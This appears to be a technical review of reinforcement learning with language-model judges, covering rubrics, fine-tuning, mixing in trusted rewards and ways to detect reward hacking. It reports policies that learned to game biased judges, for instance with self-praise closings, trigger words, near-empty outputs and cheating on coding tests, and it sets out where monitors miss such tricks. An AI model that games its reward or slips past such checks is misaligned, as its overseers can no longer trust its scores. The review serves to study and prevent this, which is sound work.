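A stronger rubric writer can partly make up for the lack of reference answers. Without references, rubrics from GPT-4o led to a score of 34.2 per cent, and those from five other models to scores between 31.1 and 32.7. Differences of about a point are probably not meaningful, since what appears to be the same reference-based set-up scored 35.9 per cent in one experiment and 37.2 in another.

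Gunjal and colleagues also directly measured how rubrics affect the judge. They took about 3,000 medical answers that clinicians had approved and had a language model write a worse version of each. Judges of every size were better at identifying the approved answer when they had a rubric, and better still when the rubric came from a reference answer, with small judges improving the most.

These experiments show that better rubrics make a judge more accurate and produce better policies, but not that training becomes tolerant of the remaining bias. In the Scale AI study, a language model generated the rubrics with the help of reference responses, and GPT-4o-mini still credited more and more claims that the panel rejected. In the study of reasoning judges, gpt-oss-120b's own rubrics raised a 14-billion-parameter judge's agreement from 87.8 to 89.7, and the policies still learned to exploit the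 judge.

### Does fine-tuning first protect the policy?

Developers usually fine-tune a model on good example answers before they begin reinforcement learning. In theory, this could make a biased judge either less or more harmful. Fine-tuning on plain, direct answers might make self-praise too rare for reinforcement learning to amplify, even if the judge scores it highly. But if the example answers often end with "feel free to ask", the model would learn a phrase that a biased judge rewards.

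Testing this requires at least four training runs: a fine-tuned model and one without fine-tuning, each trained once with a biased judge and once with an unbiased one. If bias lowers the final score by ten points without fine-tuning and by only three with it, fine-tuning has made training more tolerant of bias. Comparing only the two runs with the biased judge wouldn't show this, because the fine-tuned model might have started out better.

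No published study appears to have varied a judge's bias while holding fine-tuning fixed and then repeated the comparison without fine-tuning. Gupta and Joshi don't report one in their survey of 58 studies.

Gunjal and colleagues started with a model that had not been fine-tuned, and the policies trained with their four judges finished within 2.9 points of each other when the judges had rubrics. The RaRE experiments also started with a model that had not been fine-tuned, and their spread was 4.3 points. QUBRIC used a fine-tuned model, and its range was 1.5 points on Arena-Hard's difficult prompts. These results do not show that fine-tuning makes the choice of judge less important, because the three studies used different prompts, judges, tests and lengths of training.

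The studies with clear reward hacking point the other way. Mahmoud and colleagues started from instruction-tuned models of three sizes, and Liu, Yu and colleagues started from three post-trained models. All of these models learned to exploit a judge. Ordinary fine-tuning therefore isn't enough to prevent reward hacking, although these studies can't show whether the hacking would have been worse without it.

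Fine-tuning can also teach a model to cheat. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which six models first learned from example solutions to coding tasks, 1.2 per cent of which cheated the tests. Two of the six, both from the Qwen family, began cheating within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their real performance collapsed. Among eight models trained without this stage, two also learned to cheat, but their performance levelled off. Removing the examples that failed a correct check prevented the cheating learned from fine-tuning. For a biased judge, the equivalent precaution would be to remove example answers that the judge scores highly but a more trustworthy evaluator rejects.

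### Mixing in a trusted reward

A trusted source of rewards can correct the judge even if a developer can use it only occasionally. Egashira and colleagues tested this in their arithmetic experiments with trigger words and other checking errors by replacing the faulty checker with a correct one at regular intervals.

Using the correct checker on one step in ten mostly restored accuracy in cases where the faulty checker alone would have made it level off early, though accuracy rose more slowly than with correct rewards throughout. Where the faulty checker caused a collapse, one correct step in ten only slowed it, but using the correct checker on every second step prevented it.

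The more damaging fault probably needed more frequent correction for the same reason that the policy ignored a trigger that worked only half the time. When the correct checker is used on one step in ten, the trigger gets an average reward of 0.9, so replacing correct working with the trigger increases the reward unless the policy already solves more than 90 per cent of the problems. When the correct checker is used on every second step, the trigger's average reward falls to 0.5. The policies in these experiments started at about 20 per cent and reached about 90 per cent with correct rewards.

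In most cases, the policy kept using the trigger and learned to combine it with correct answers. The faulty checker then passed every response, so all the responses in a group tied and the steps with that checker no longer changed the policy. After that, the policy learned only from the steps with the correct checker.

A judge that gives graded scores would probably affect training even if every response contained the phrase it favours. The bonus for the phrase would cancel, but the judge's noise and other biases would still give the responses different scores and so change the policy. The scores would also contain some information about quality, whereas those of a checker that passes everything contain none. Nobody appears to have tested whether the noise and biases or the information about quality would have the larger effect.

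For open-ended tasks, the trusted reward would have to come from people or a much stronger judge. Patel and colleagues' experiments used 64 prompts per step and eight responses per prompt. At that size, replacing the judge on one step in ten would require 25,600 trusted ratings over 500 steps, and replacing it on every second step would require 128,000. A stronger judge could supply that many, but the policy would then be training partly on that judge's scores, and in the study of reasoning judges, a small policy learned to produce text that misled gpt-oss-120b.

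Choosing where to use trusted ratings may reduce the number needed. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments in which a model treated its own most common answer as correct, which eventually caused performance to collapse. Supplying correct answers for 20 per cent of the problems prevented the collapse when the method selected the problems, but not when they were chosen at random. These problems had definite answers. For a judge, the closest equivalent might be to check the responses whose scores have risen fastest, since a newly learned trick for gaining higher scores would show up there.

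## How can a team tell whether judge scores still track quality?

The training reward can keep rising after quality has stopped improving. In all four Scale AI runs, the training judge's score was highest at or very near the end, but in the two runs with the weak judge, Mahmoud and colleagues' panel of stronger models gave its highest scores around the middle. A team therefore needs other evidence about the judge before training and about the policy during training.

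### Accuracy on a fixed test

The usual test before training measures how often a judge agrees with trusted labels on a fixed set of responses, but a higher agreement rate doesn't guarantee a better policy. *xVerify* (2025) introduced language models that check answers against a key. Even the smallest, with half a billion parameters, beat every other method in the comparison except GPT-4o. Yet Gupta and Joshi report that training with xVerify added only 0.8 points over training with Math-Verify, a much less accurate rule-based program.

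This is probably partly because policies adapt to a checker's quirks. Rule-based checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers in an unexpected format. Gupta and Joshi note that policies learn to put their answers in the format Math-Verify accepts. Those errors then matter much less in training, though they still lower Math-Verify's score on a fixed test.

A judge's accuracy matters more when the policy can't easily avoid the judge's errors. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) tested checkers on 168 answers on which Math-Verify and OpenAI's o3 had disagreed. GPT-OSS-120B matched the correct labels 95.24 per cent of the time and Math-Verify 5.95 per cent. Because the sample included only disagreements, Math-Verify looks far worse than it would on ordinary answers. But in training runs with Qwen3-4B, a strong language-model checker became important when the answers were hard to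 check.

A more accurate reward sometimes produces a worse policy. The checklist judge mentioned earlier was less accurate than specialised reward models but produced better policies. In the comparison of true/false verdicts with ratings from 0 to 10, the stronger judge's ratings were less accurate than its verdicts but usually produced the better policy.

A fixed test also goes out of date as the policy changes. Gupta and Joshi cite a judge that, without an answer key, caught 68 per cent of the wrong answers from weak models but only 17 per cent of those from strong ones. The cited study compared different models, not stages of one training run, so it only suggests what might happen to a judge during training.

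### Picking the best of four responses

Most tests also pool responses to different prompts, which can make a judge look better than it is at comparing responses to the same prompt. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured this using best-of-N selection, where a judge scores N responses to a prompt and the highest-scoring one is selected. Llama models wrote four responses to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. GPT-5 rated every response from 0 to 100 at temperature 0.

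Across all the responses, GPT-5's ratings correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores. Subtracting each prompt's average from both lowered the correlation to 0.27. Differences between prompts accounted for 74 per cent of the variance in GPT-5's ratings and 81 per cent of the variance in the reference scores.

Landesberg's main measure is recovery, the share of the possible improvement over random choice that the judge achieves:

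recovery = (quality of judge's choice − quality of random choice) / (quality of best choice − quality of random choice)

Recovery is the share of the gap between a random choice and the best choice that the judge's choice closes. If a random choice averages 0.70, the best choice 0.90 and the judge's choice 0.75, recovery is 0.05/0.20, or 25 per cent. GPT-5's recovery was 21.0 per cent. It picked the best response for 31.6 per cent of prompts, compared with the 25 per cent expected from random choice.

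Ties were a large part of the problem. GPT-5 used only about 20 values on the scale from 0 to 100 and gave both responses the same rating in 67 per cent of pairs. In a separate test on 7,000 pairs, asking it to compare the two responses directly raised recovery from 21.1 to 61.2 per cent. The judge could often identify the better response even when it rated both equally. But direct comparison did worse than ratings in a stricter test with four responses and a limit on tokens.

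Landesberg then tried five other judges on 500 of the prompts:

| Judge | Correlation, all responses | Correlation within a prompt | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

The correlation across all responses ranks these five judges in the same order as recovery does, so it worked well for choosing among them. But it is a poor guide to whether a judge is good enough, because it depends so much on the test set. When Landesberg added a deliberately bad response to each prompt, GPT-5's overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82, though it was no better at telling the other four responses apart.

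Landesberg didn't train a policy, but the within-prompt correlation indicates how strongly GRPO would push one toward quality. GRPO's advantages are standardised scores, so a response whose true quality is one standard deviation above its group's mean gets an average advantage roughly equal to that correlation. At 0.27, the push toward quality is about a quarter as strong as it would be with a perfect judge. Repeated scoring can't reveal this problem, because any consistent preference counts as signal in the signal-to-noise ratio.

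The closest match to GRPO was a pilot in which one model wrote all the responses to each prompt. The overall correlation was 0.70, but recovery was 2.2 per cent. The pilot used only 24 prompts, so the exact recovery figure is unreliable.

A team can run this test on its own policy, but it needs trusted scores for several responses per prompt. Eight responses to each of 200 prompts would require 1,600 scores. The result applies to the policy at the time of the test and can't show what the policy will learn to exploit later.

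### Comparing the policy with and without the rubric

The most direct check during training is to have a panel of better judges regrade a sample of responses. Each of Mahmoud and colleagues' regular checks took 900 calls, one per panel member for each response, for a total of about 17,000 over a 475-step run. This method misses any mistake that the panel shares with the training judge.

They also propose a check that needs no judge, the self-internalization gap. It measures how closely the policy's ordinary responses resemble those it writes when it can see the rubric:

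1. Put the rubric in the policy's instructions and have it write ten responses to each of 300 test prompts.
2. Calculate the average log-probability per token that the policy gives each response with the rubric in view.
3. Calculate the same figure for the same text with only the user's prompt in view.
4. Subtract the figure in step 2 from the figure in step 3, and average over all the responses.

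Suppose a response's average log-probability is −0.5 with the rubric and −0.8 without it. The gap of −0.3 means that removing the rubric makes a typical token 26 per cent less likely. If the gap later shrinks to −0.1, removing the rubric makes a typical token only 10 per cent less likely, so the policy has moved closer to writing what the rubric asks for without being shown the rubric.

This works only if the rubric-guided responses are good, as they were in the two runs with the weak judge. The panel gave the untrained policy's rubric-guided responses 0.75 in medicine and 0.65 in science, higher than the policy ever scored without seeing the rubric. The scores for rubric-guided responses stayed high throughout training.

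Across the four main runs, the gap's correlation with the panel's reward was between 0.91 and 0.97. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because any two measures that rise early in training and then level off will correlate strongly. The timing of the peaks is better evidence. In every run, the gap came closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's highest reward. In medical runs with the weak judge, the gap and the panel's reward peaked at the same step for the 7- and 14-billion-parameter policies, while the gap peaked 75 steps before the panel's reward for the 32-billion-parameter policy.

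A team can therefore save checkpoints and keep the one where the gap was closest to zero. In those three medical runs, the panel's reward at that checkpoint was at most 0.13 per cent below its highest value, compared with 0.45 to 1.81 per cent below at the checkpoint with the highest training reward. The benefit is small by this measure because the panel's reward mostly levelled off instead of collapsing.

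Each check requires 3,000 new responses and the policy's token probabilities, which a team training its own model can access. It also requires a rubric, so it doesn't apply directly to a judge that gives one overall rating without written criteria.

The gap can't detect faults that the rubric leaves out. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap kept shrinking to the end, yet the panel preferred the starting model when it graded without the rubric. The gap may also miss a habit that the policy shows both with and without the rubric in view. If the policy learns to end every response with "feel free to ask", the phrase is equally likely in both cases and adds nothing to the gap. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test the gap on planted biases of this kind.

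### Searching the training log

Wang and colleagues, who planted the biases in CHERRL, built an agent that looks for such habits. It reads a log of the training steps, prompts, rubrics, responses and overall scores. It can't see the clean scores or the bonus, and nobody tells it which bias to look for.

The agent is a language model that can read samples, calculate statistics and run its own Python code. It usually compares early responses with late ones, picks out a suspicious feature and measures how common that feature is at different steps. It then narrows down when the feature started to become more common and issues an alert with its evidence. If no suspicion holds up, it can finish without an alert.

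The table compares its estimates with the known starts of exploitation. Wang and colleagues gave the same logs to Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent.

| Planted bias | Known start (range) | Detection agent, Qwen3.5-plus | Claude Code, Qwen3.5-plus | Claude Code, Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, tone | 68 (68–79) | 75 | 91 | 90 |
| HealthBench, lexical | 91 (91–95) | 86 | 96 | 110 |
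| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 454 | 474 | 450 |
| VerInstruct, lexical | 116 (115–161) | 132 | 220 | 151 |
| VerInstruct, format | 301 (301–443) | 383 | 341 | 121 |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 482 | 490 | 470 |

The detection agent found exploitation in all six runs. Four of its estimates fell within the known ranges, and the other two were five and six steps early. Claude Code, using the same underlying model, missed the ranges by a total of 80 steps, compared with 11 for the detection agent. A simpler monitor, which read three responses and their reasoning at each of 16 steps, found no exploitation in the three HealthBench runs.

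The false-alarm rate is unknown, because Wang and colleagues report results only for runs in which exploitation occurred. Testing the detection agent on their two runs in which the planted bias never took hold would have been an obvious next step. The only false alarms they could measure were alerts that came too early. The detection agent's early alerts were minor, but Claude Code raised the alarm 180 steps early on the format bias with Opus and 302 steps early on HealthBench self-praise with Haiku, a smaller model.

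Whether an alert comes too early depends on how the start is defined. Two of the researchers read high-scoring responses from shortly before the official start of the HealthBench self-praise run, and 90 per cent already showed at least a weak form of the feature, so an alert six steps early was hardly a mistake in that case.

The agent worked on complete logs after training had finished, so it could compare the start of a run with the end, where the habit was obvious. The experiment shows that the agent can work out afterwards when exploitation began, but not how soon it would notice during training.

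It was also less reliable at diagnosing problems than at dating them. It labelled the "feel free" closing as inflated length, though it did cite the phrase as evidence. A team that acted on the label alone might add a length penalty and leave the bias in place.

An investigation costs about five cents, so a team could repeat it throughout a run. A bigger limitation than cost is that each test run had a single planted bias that left visible traces in the text. The agent might not notice a gradual increase in false medical claims, for example. Gupta and Joshi describe a detector for cheating by coding agents. Its F1 rose from 0.45 to 0.63 when it compared ten attempts at once, but it still scored no more than 0.4 on cheating that depended on the meaning of the code.

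A simpler way to check whether rewards depend on wording is to rephrase each response once and score it again. In another study that Gupta and Joshi cite, researchers trained a policy with a model that scores individual steps of reasoning. When they rephrased the policy's responses, 43 per cent of its reward gain disappeared. The check misses tricks that still work after rephrasing, such as self-praise, and a careless rewrite can lower the score of a good response.

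### What to measure and report

Gupta and Joshi propose a list of items that studies should report, so that others can tell whether a policy really improved. Several apply to language-model judges:

- **The judge.** Report its exact version, whether it scores criteria separately or together, and how often it returns an invalid response. Identify the evaluator used for the final results separately.
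- **Error rates.** Measure false positives and false negatives on the policy's own outputs, at the start and end of training.
- **Deliberate attacks.** Test whether the judge accepts empty or meaningless responses. In one experiment, a policy trained with a vulnerable judge ended up writing just "Thought Process:" in 94 per cent of its outputs.
- **A trusted reward.** Plot it beside the training reward, and give results for both the best checkpoint and the last.
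- **Comparison runs.** Repeat the training to show how much results vary, use more than one family of models, and include a run with random rewards.

The judge's error rates at the end of training are the easiest to overlook. Mahmoud and colleagues, for example, chose their judges using error rates on the untrained policy's responses. Suppose a judge has a false-positive rate a of 0.1 and a false-negative rate b of 0.2. Checking its verdicts on 200 responses that should pass and 200 that should fail would estimate 1 − a − b as 0.70, give or take 0.07, if the errors are independent. Doing this at the start and end of training takes 800 trusted verdicts and measures the change in 1 − a − b to within about 0.10. For ratings from 1 to 10, the closest equivalent is the within-prompt correlation between the judge's scores and trusted scores at the same two points.

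A newly learned trick may not show up in average error rates if it affects only a few criteria. Those rates also don't cover anything the rubric omits, so the trusted evaluator has to grade some responses without the rubric. Repeating the training takes by far the most computing of the listed checks. One of Mahmoud and colleagues' main runs took about a day and a half on 16 high-end processors.
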